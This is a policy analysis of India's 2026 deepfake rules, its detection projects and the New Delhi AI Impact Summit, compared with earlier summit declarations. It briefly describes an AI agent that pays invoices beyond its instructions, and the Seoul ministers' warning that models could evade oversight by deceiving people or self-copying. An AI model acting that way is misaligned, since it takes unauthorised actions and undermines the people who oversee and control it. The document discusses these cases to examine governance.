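WITNESS argues that the short deadlines encourage platforms to remove content first and review it later. The liability rules add to this pressure by making removal the safer choice when a platform is in doubt. Indian law's "safe harbour" protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform that knowingly fails to act on unlawful synthetic content breaches its legal duties and may lose this protection. MeitY assures platforms that they will not lose it by removing content under the rules, even with automated tools.

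It can also benefit people who want to suppress real evidence. A politician filmed taking a bribe could claim that the video is a deepfake, and a platform with three hours to obey an official notice has little time to check. Satire is also at risk. Probir Roy Chowdhury, a partner at the law firm JSA, says in the firm's *India's deepfake rules tighten platform liability* that telling satire from malicious disinformation often depends on context and intent, which platforms cannot easily judge at scale.

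The government's main answer is that the danger comes from how fast a fake spreads, so removal the next day is often too late. Deepak Goyal of MeitY's cyber law division said at the summit that "the issue is the amplification", as BestMediaInfo's *MeitY says viral spread is the biggest risk from synthetic media* reports. The ministry also says that educational material, and technical changes that misrepresent nothing, are exempt from labelling, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*.

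The argument about speed is persuasive for intimate images, where WITNESS accepts fast removal. But the exemptions do not help someone whose real video a platform has mistaken for a fake. WITNESS asks for notice to users and a right to appeal, and objects that the amendments provide neither. The older parts of the IT Rules let users appeal to government-appointed committees, but these aim to decide within thirty days, which is a long wait for someone whose election footage was removed in three hours.

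WITNESS also objects that the rules concentrate on platforms and leave out the developers whose tools make the images. The case of Grok, the chatbot on X, supports this. One analysis WITNESS cites found that people were using it to create 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, they could make another 13,400 before the two-hour deadline for a platform to remove the first.

### Courts and further amendments

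Indian courts were already acting against deepfakes under older law. Nadkarni reports that in April 2026 the Bombay High Court indicated it would order the removal of deepfake videos and voice clones of the actor Kartik Aaryan. Days later, the Delhi High Court barred the use of AI to exploit the likeness of another actor, Allu Arjun. Both cases concerned personality rights, which protect a person's name, image and voice. Few victims of deepfakes could afford such a lawsuit, so the two-hour complaint procedure matters more to most of them.

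A public-interest case in the Gujarat High Court seeks stronger regulation of deepfakes. The court directed X to join Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send removal notices to platforms. On 14 August X asked the court to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In September the Supreme Court halted the Gujarat proceedings while it considered the central government's request that it take over the case, as Jain (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*.

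Meanwhile, MeitY was proposing further changes to the IT Rules. One would require labels to be "continuous and clearly visible" throughout a video, according to Nadkarni. This would make it harder to remove a label by trimming the first few seconds. Another draft concerned platforms' compliance with the ministry's advisories and its oversight of digital media. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) sought responses to this draft by 14 April. The Editors Guild of India and the online publishers' association DIGIPUB called for the "unconditional withdrawal" of the proposed amendments, which they considered a threat to press freedom.

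### The Indian detection projects

The domestic Safe and Trusted AI pillar is paying for new detectors. MeitY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced five projects that a committee had chosen from more than 400 proposals. Three of them concern deepfakes:

- Saakshya, from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, uses several AI agents that can look up reference material while they examine a suspected deepfake.
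- AI Vishleshak, from IIT Mandi and the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh, looks for deepfakes in sound and video and for forged handwritten signatures. Its developers want it to explain its findings, withstand attempts to fool it and work on unfamiliar kinds of material.
- IIT Kharagpur is building a detector that recognises cloned voices in real time.

Official publicity has overstated the number of deepfake detection projects. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh* (2026) reported that the government had approved 13 projects for deepfake detection. Thirteen is the total for the whole pillar, including projects such as Anvil that do not detect deepfakes.

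MeitY gave no accuracy figures when it announced the three detectors. By August 2026 the government was presenting Saakshya and AI Vishleshak as part of its defences against deepfakes, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). AI Vishleshak has the most promising setting, because a forensic laboratory mostly examines material already under suspicion, and an expert can check the result before it reaches a court. Before running any of the three on every upload, a platform would need to know how often the detector flags real recordings as fake, including compressed clips in India's many languages.

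## What "safety" meant in New Delhi and at the earlier summits

The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "safe" or "safety", although the "Safe and Trusted AI" working group was behind part of it. The heading over the group's work is "Secure and Trusted AI". How much governments gave up with that change depends on what "secure" and "trusted" can cover.

### Four terms and three failures

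Governments did not define these terms in any of the four summit declarations. In common technical use they mean different things:

- Safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm, whether through its own errors and behaviour or because someone misuses it.
- Security means protection against people who try to break into a system, steal from it or tamper with it.
- Trustworthiness means that a system deserves reliance for a particular job. It requires safety and security, along with accuracy, fairness and privacy, and evidence of all of them.
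- Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system. They may trust one that does not deserve it.

Suppose a clinic uses a program that spots 90 of every 100 cases of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The nurses have seen other software fail, so they act on only a third of its alerts, and 30 patients get treatment instead of 90. The program is safe, secure and trustworthy, but it does little good because the nurses don't trust it. Results from a local trial might persuade them.

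A farming chatbot can have the opposite problem of being trusted too much. Because it gives good advice in Hindi, farmers also trust it in Santali. It is just as fluent there, but 5% of the pesticide doses it recommends in Santali are dangerous. If 1,000 farmers ask for a dose in Santali and 40% follow the answer, about 20 will use a dangerous amount. If a publicity campaign increases trust and 80% follow the answer, the number doubles to about 40.

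Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its accounts and asks for a list of overdue invoices. The agent makes the list, then also pays the invoices, using a password the company gave it. If "security" means only keeping attackers out, it would not cover this case, because no one broke in. A broader reading could cover it, since a security engineer might object that the agent had more access than it needed.

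Ravindran defended the summit's vocabulary in the Singh and Ravindran interview. "Trust is broader than safety," he said, because AI should be safe and people should also see it as safe. The X-ray program supports this view. But "trusted" describes only how people see a system, so the chatbot counts as trusted because the farmers see it as safe. The Declaration uses the better word, "trustworthy", in the paragraph under the heading.

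Ravindran also defines safety broadly. He counts the replacement of workers as a safety issue because he does not think AI is ready to act independently in their jobs. When asked which risk gets too little attention, he chose people's emotional dependence on AI.

### The four declarations compared

Time reported that the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The table compares what governments endorsed at each summit. It draws on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the Paris statement of February 2025 and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The last column shows how often "safety" appears in the body of each text, followed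 in brackets by the total for "safety" and "safe" together.

| Summit | Risks named | Means proposed | Signatories | Uses of "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; also bias, privacy and deceptive content | Joint research, safety testing, national policies based on risk | 28 countries and the EU | 12 (15) |
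| Seoul, 2024 | A "broad range of risks", none singled out | Cooperation between AI safety institutes, research, policies based on risk | 10 countries and the EU | 8 (12) |
| Paris, 2025 | Market concentration, digital divides, threats to reliable information | Public-interest AI projects, wider access, international dialogue | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 4 (6) |
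| New Delhi, 2026 | None by name, only "potential security aspects" | Voluntary industry measures, technical solutions, the Trusted AI Commons | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | 0 (0) |

Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Their figures for Bletchley and Paris match a count that includes the word "safe" as well as "safety", but the same method gives 12 for Seoul. The drop from Bletchley to Seoul is also misleading. The Seoul Declaration is a little over half as long as Bletchley's and uses the word at least as often for its length, so the real decline began in Paris.

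Some of Carnegie India's signatory figures are wrong or inconsistent. Its table gives nine countries for Seoul but lists ten. For Paris, it gives 57 states in one place and 58 in another, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories, including the Vatican and the two unions. For New Delhi, Carnegie India reports 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, but the Indian ministry's list has 92 entries in total, including the EU and IFAD.

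The Bletchley and New Delhi summits differed less than is often suggested. Carnegie India associates Bletchley with "existential" risk, but the Bletchley Declaration does not use that word. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, but it also calls fairness, bias and privacy critically important and welcomes policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

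Ministers made the most specific statement about extreme risks in Seoul, where they met the day after the leaders. They recognised that a model could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and that a model could evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. The accounting agent is a milder case of the same problem, since it did something nobody had authorised. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

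India was among the 27 countries that, with the EU, joined that ministerial statement. Carnegie India lists India as a notable absence from Seoul, but India was missing only from the leaders' declaration. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also joined the ministerial statement, so rich countries were not the only ones willing to sign on to a text about extreme risks.

### From "safety" to "secure and trusted"

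The "AI Safety Commons" of the Chennai meeting had become the "Trusted AI Commons" by February, although Carnegie India still used the old name in April. Neither the Declaration nor Ravindran's interview explains the change. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push for "safety" in the Declaration, but they do not say why.

Two other governments had already dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under their new names.

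In New Delhi, the wording on safety changed as well as the summit's name. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the "potential risks" of frontier AI and of ways to address them. The New Delhi Declaration says only that deepening understanding of "potential security aspects" "remains important", and it never uses the word "risk". A government that wanted to raise the accounting agent's behaviour under this text would have to argue that it was a security matter, or that an agent which exceeds its instructions is not trustworthy.

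In the Declaration, governments "recognize" the development of the Commons, which is stronger wording than they use for the Global AI Impact Commons and the charter on access to AI resources. They only "take note of" those two, a phrase that in UN usage implies neither approval nor disapproval. Recognition still creates no obligations, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the Declaration.

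That helps explain how the United States could endorse it. The American government had declined to sign in Paris, where Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", in the words of Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the US delegation to New Delhi (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Kratsios told the New Delhi summit on 20 February that "We totally reject global governance of AI", and AFP reported the speech in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Declaration came out a day later with the United States among its endorsers.

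The two positions are compatible, because the Declaration sets up no regulator and imposes no duties. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation. The endorsement is weaker evidence of agreement about safety, because endorsing the Declaration required agreeing to so little on that subject.

Britain also endorsed the Declaration after refusing to sign in Paris. It had complained that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and did too little about AI's effects on national security. The New Delhi text does not mention national security either, so it does not appear to address the British objection.

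### What the companies promised

Companies made separate pledges at the summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026) names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Ravindran said that two companies, which he did not name, declined to sign and that this "sidetracked" the process.

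The companies made two voluntary promises. The first is to study how people use their AI systems and publish anonymous, aggregate figures by the next summit. MeitY wants this evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The second is to improve tests of how well AI works in different languages, cultures and practical settings. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme the OECD runs for AI developers.

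At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*). They promised to set limits for unacceptable risk, explain how they would stay within them, and not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Other organisations joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

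A company might find before launch that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Under the Seoul commitments, it should compare the result with the limit it has set, add safeguards, and hold the model back if they are not enough. Under the New Delhi commitments, it would publish figures on how customers use the model and test it in more languages, neither of which would require it to delay the launch.

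The New Delhi promises did not replace the Seoul ones, and seven of the eleven companies The Asia Group names had made both. The other four, all Indian, were not among the original sixteen at Seoul. The New Delhi summit was an obvious opportunity for them to make a first pledge on severe risks, but the organisers did not propose one.

Language testing is still safety work. It could catch the chatbot's dangerous doses in Santali, which an English test would miss. It could also help with severe risks, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The ministers at Seoul had already asked for tests that account for cultural and linguistic diversity, and in New Delhi companies promised to work on them. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement clear but non-binding and credits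 it to years of research and advocacy.

The figures on use have less to do with safety in the usual sense. Ravindran argues that a government needs to know who uses AI, and for what, to plan for changes in employment. That is reasonable, but combined figures could show that farmers in a district ask a chatbot about pesticides without showing that it gave some of them a dangerous answer. Ravindran says the organisers kept the commitments "lightweight", and he counts it as progress that large companies agreed to consider the Global South at all.

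### The dispute over whether safety was sidelined

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said that people at the summit discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". He complained that none of this reached the official outcome, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The consultancy DGA Group, in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), likewise judged that AI safety was not the core theme it had been at Bletchley. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, was more positive. He was glad that companies had made any commitments and hoped these would lead to binding international agreements.

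Brakel is right about the texts. The Declaration contains nothing about loss of control or weapons, and the company commitments don't cover them either. But safety did come up in the discussions. Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, an international panel's review of the science that covers tests for dangerous capabilities and what developers should do when a model reaches them. Brookings concludes that safety remained on the agenda as a practical problem of testing and standards.

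Ravindran rejects the idea that the summit neglected safety. He told Singh that "more than 60 percent, I would say" of its events and discussions dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. This was an estimate in conversation, and its categories are so wide that a panel on cheaper computing power for universities would count. The notes that Carnegie India published with the interview give the figure for "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration" and leave out access, which makes it sound like stronger evidence than it is. Someone would have to count the sessions on safety alone to settle the point.

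His argument about priorities is better. AI could improve health care, schooling and government services for very many people in the Global South, and he thinks a summit there should begin with those uses and then work out which safeguards they need. He thought an exclusive focus on safety would have been "a little counterproductive". Delay does harm people, as the untreated tuberculosis patients show. But a country that runs its clinics on AI also suffers more when the AI fails or its foreign supplier loses control of it. The ministers at Seoul covered safety, innovation and inclusion in one statement, so India could have put development first and still kept a paragraph on severe risks.

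Ravindran also said it would be wrong to open the conversation by telling people there is "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". He gave no source, and he may have meant only that the risk is tiny, but published estimates are far higher. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, was 5%, which is 50,000 times his figure. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

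These estimates are opinions about an event with no precedent, and the wide gap between the specialists and the superforecasters is a reason not to rely on any one number. But even the more sceptical group's figure is 3,800 times Ravindran's. If the probability is higher than he thinks, he could still be right about where to begin a conversation in a developing country, since a health minister may reasonably want to talk about clinics first. Leaving the subject out of the Declaration would be much harder to justify.

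In the June 2026 interview, Singh asked about models that can find software weaknesses on their own and exploit them in several steps, a danger that was no longer remote. Ravindran compared the development to a "black swan", an event that nobody anticipates. He was concerned about a system that its developer had withheld from most users, but more concerned that models anyone can download seemed to have significant abilities of the same kind.

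He thought software could still be made secure. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses if they move faster than attackers, and he expected such checks to become a routine part of testing. In the meantime, he expected disruption. India has the added difficulty that it depends on other countries' frontier models for this work, and it is not clear that its own models can do it. He suggested that India use access to its large market as a bargaining tool and negotiate with governments instead of companies, but he admitted that he did not have a good answer on what a fair arrangement would look like.

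The speed may have been a surprise, but in November 2023 the governments at Bletchley, including India's, had already named cybersecurity as one of two areas of special concern. Ravindran's answer gives some support to his habit of grouping access with safety, since a country that cannot use the best model for finding weaknesses will be slower to repair its own software. It also shows why the missing paragraph on frontier risks would have been useful to India, which now needs other governments to discuss this problem with it.

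### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The companies' first figures on AI use are due by then and will be an early test of the New Delhi commitments. Ravindran hopes the Swiss will keep the focus on the Global South, produce more outcomes people can use, and secure more money to carry them out. The Trusted AI Commons, for example, is short of funds.

Singh and colleagues propose that Switzerland lead talks on what security and trustworthiness require in practice, so that governments could check whether a system meets the standard. They also suggest discussing an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models independently. This would help countries and start-ups that cannot afford their own tests. But the auditors would need developers to give them access to the models, and most of the leading developers are in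 the United States and China. Carnegie India itself thinks the leading AI powers have little interest in a global watchdog. They would more readily accept an auditor that had no power to stop a launch.
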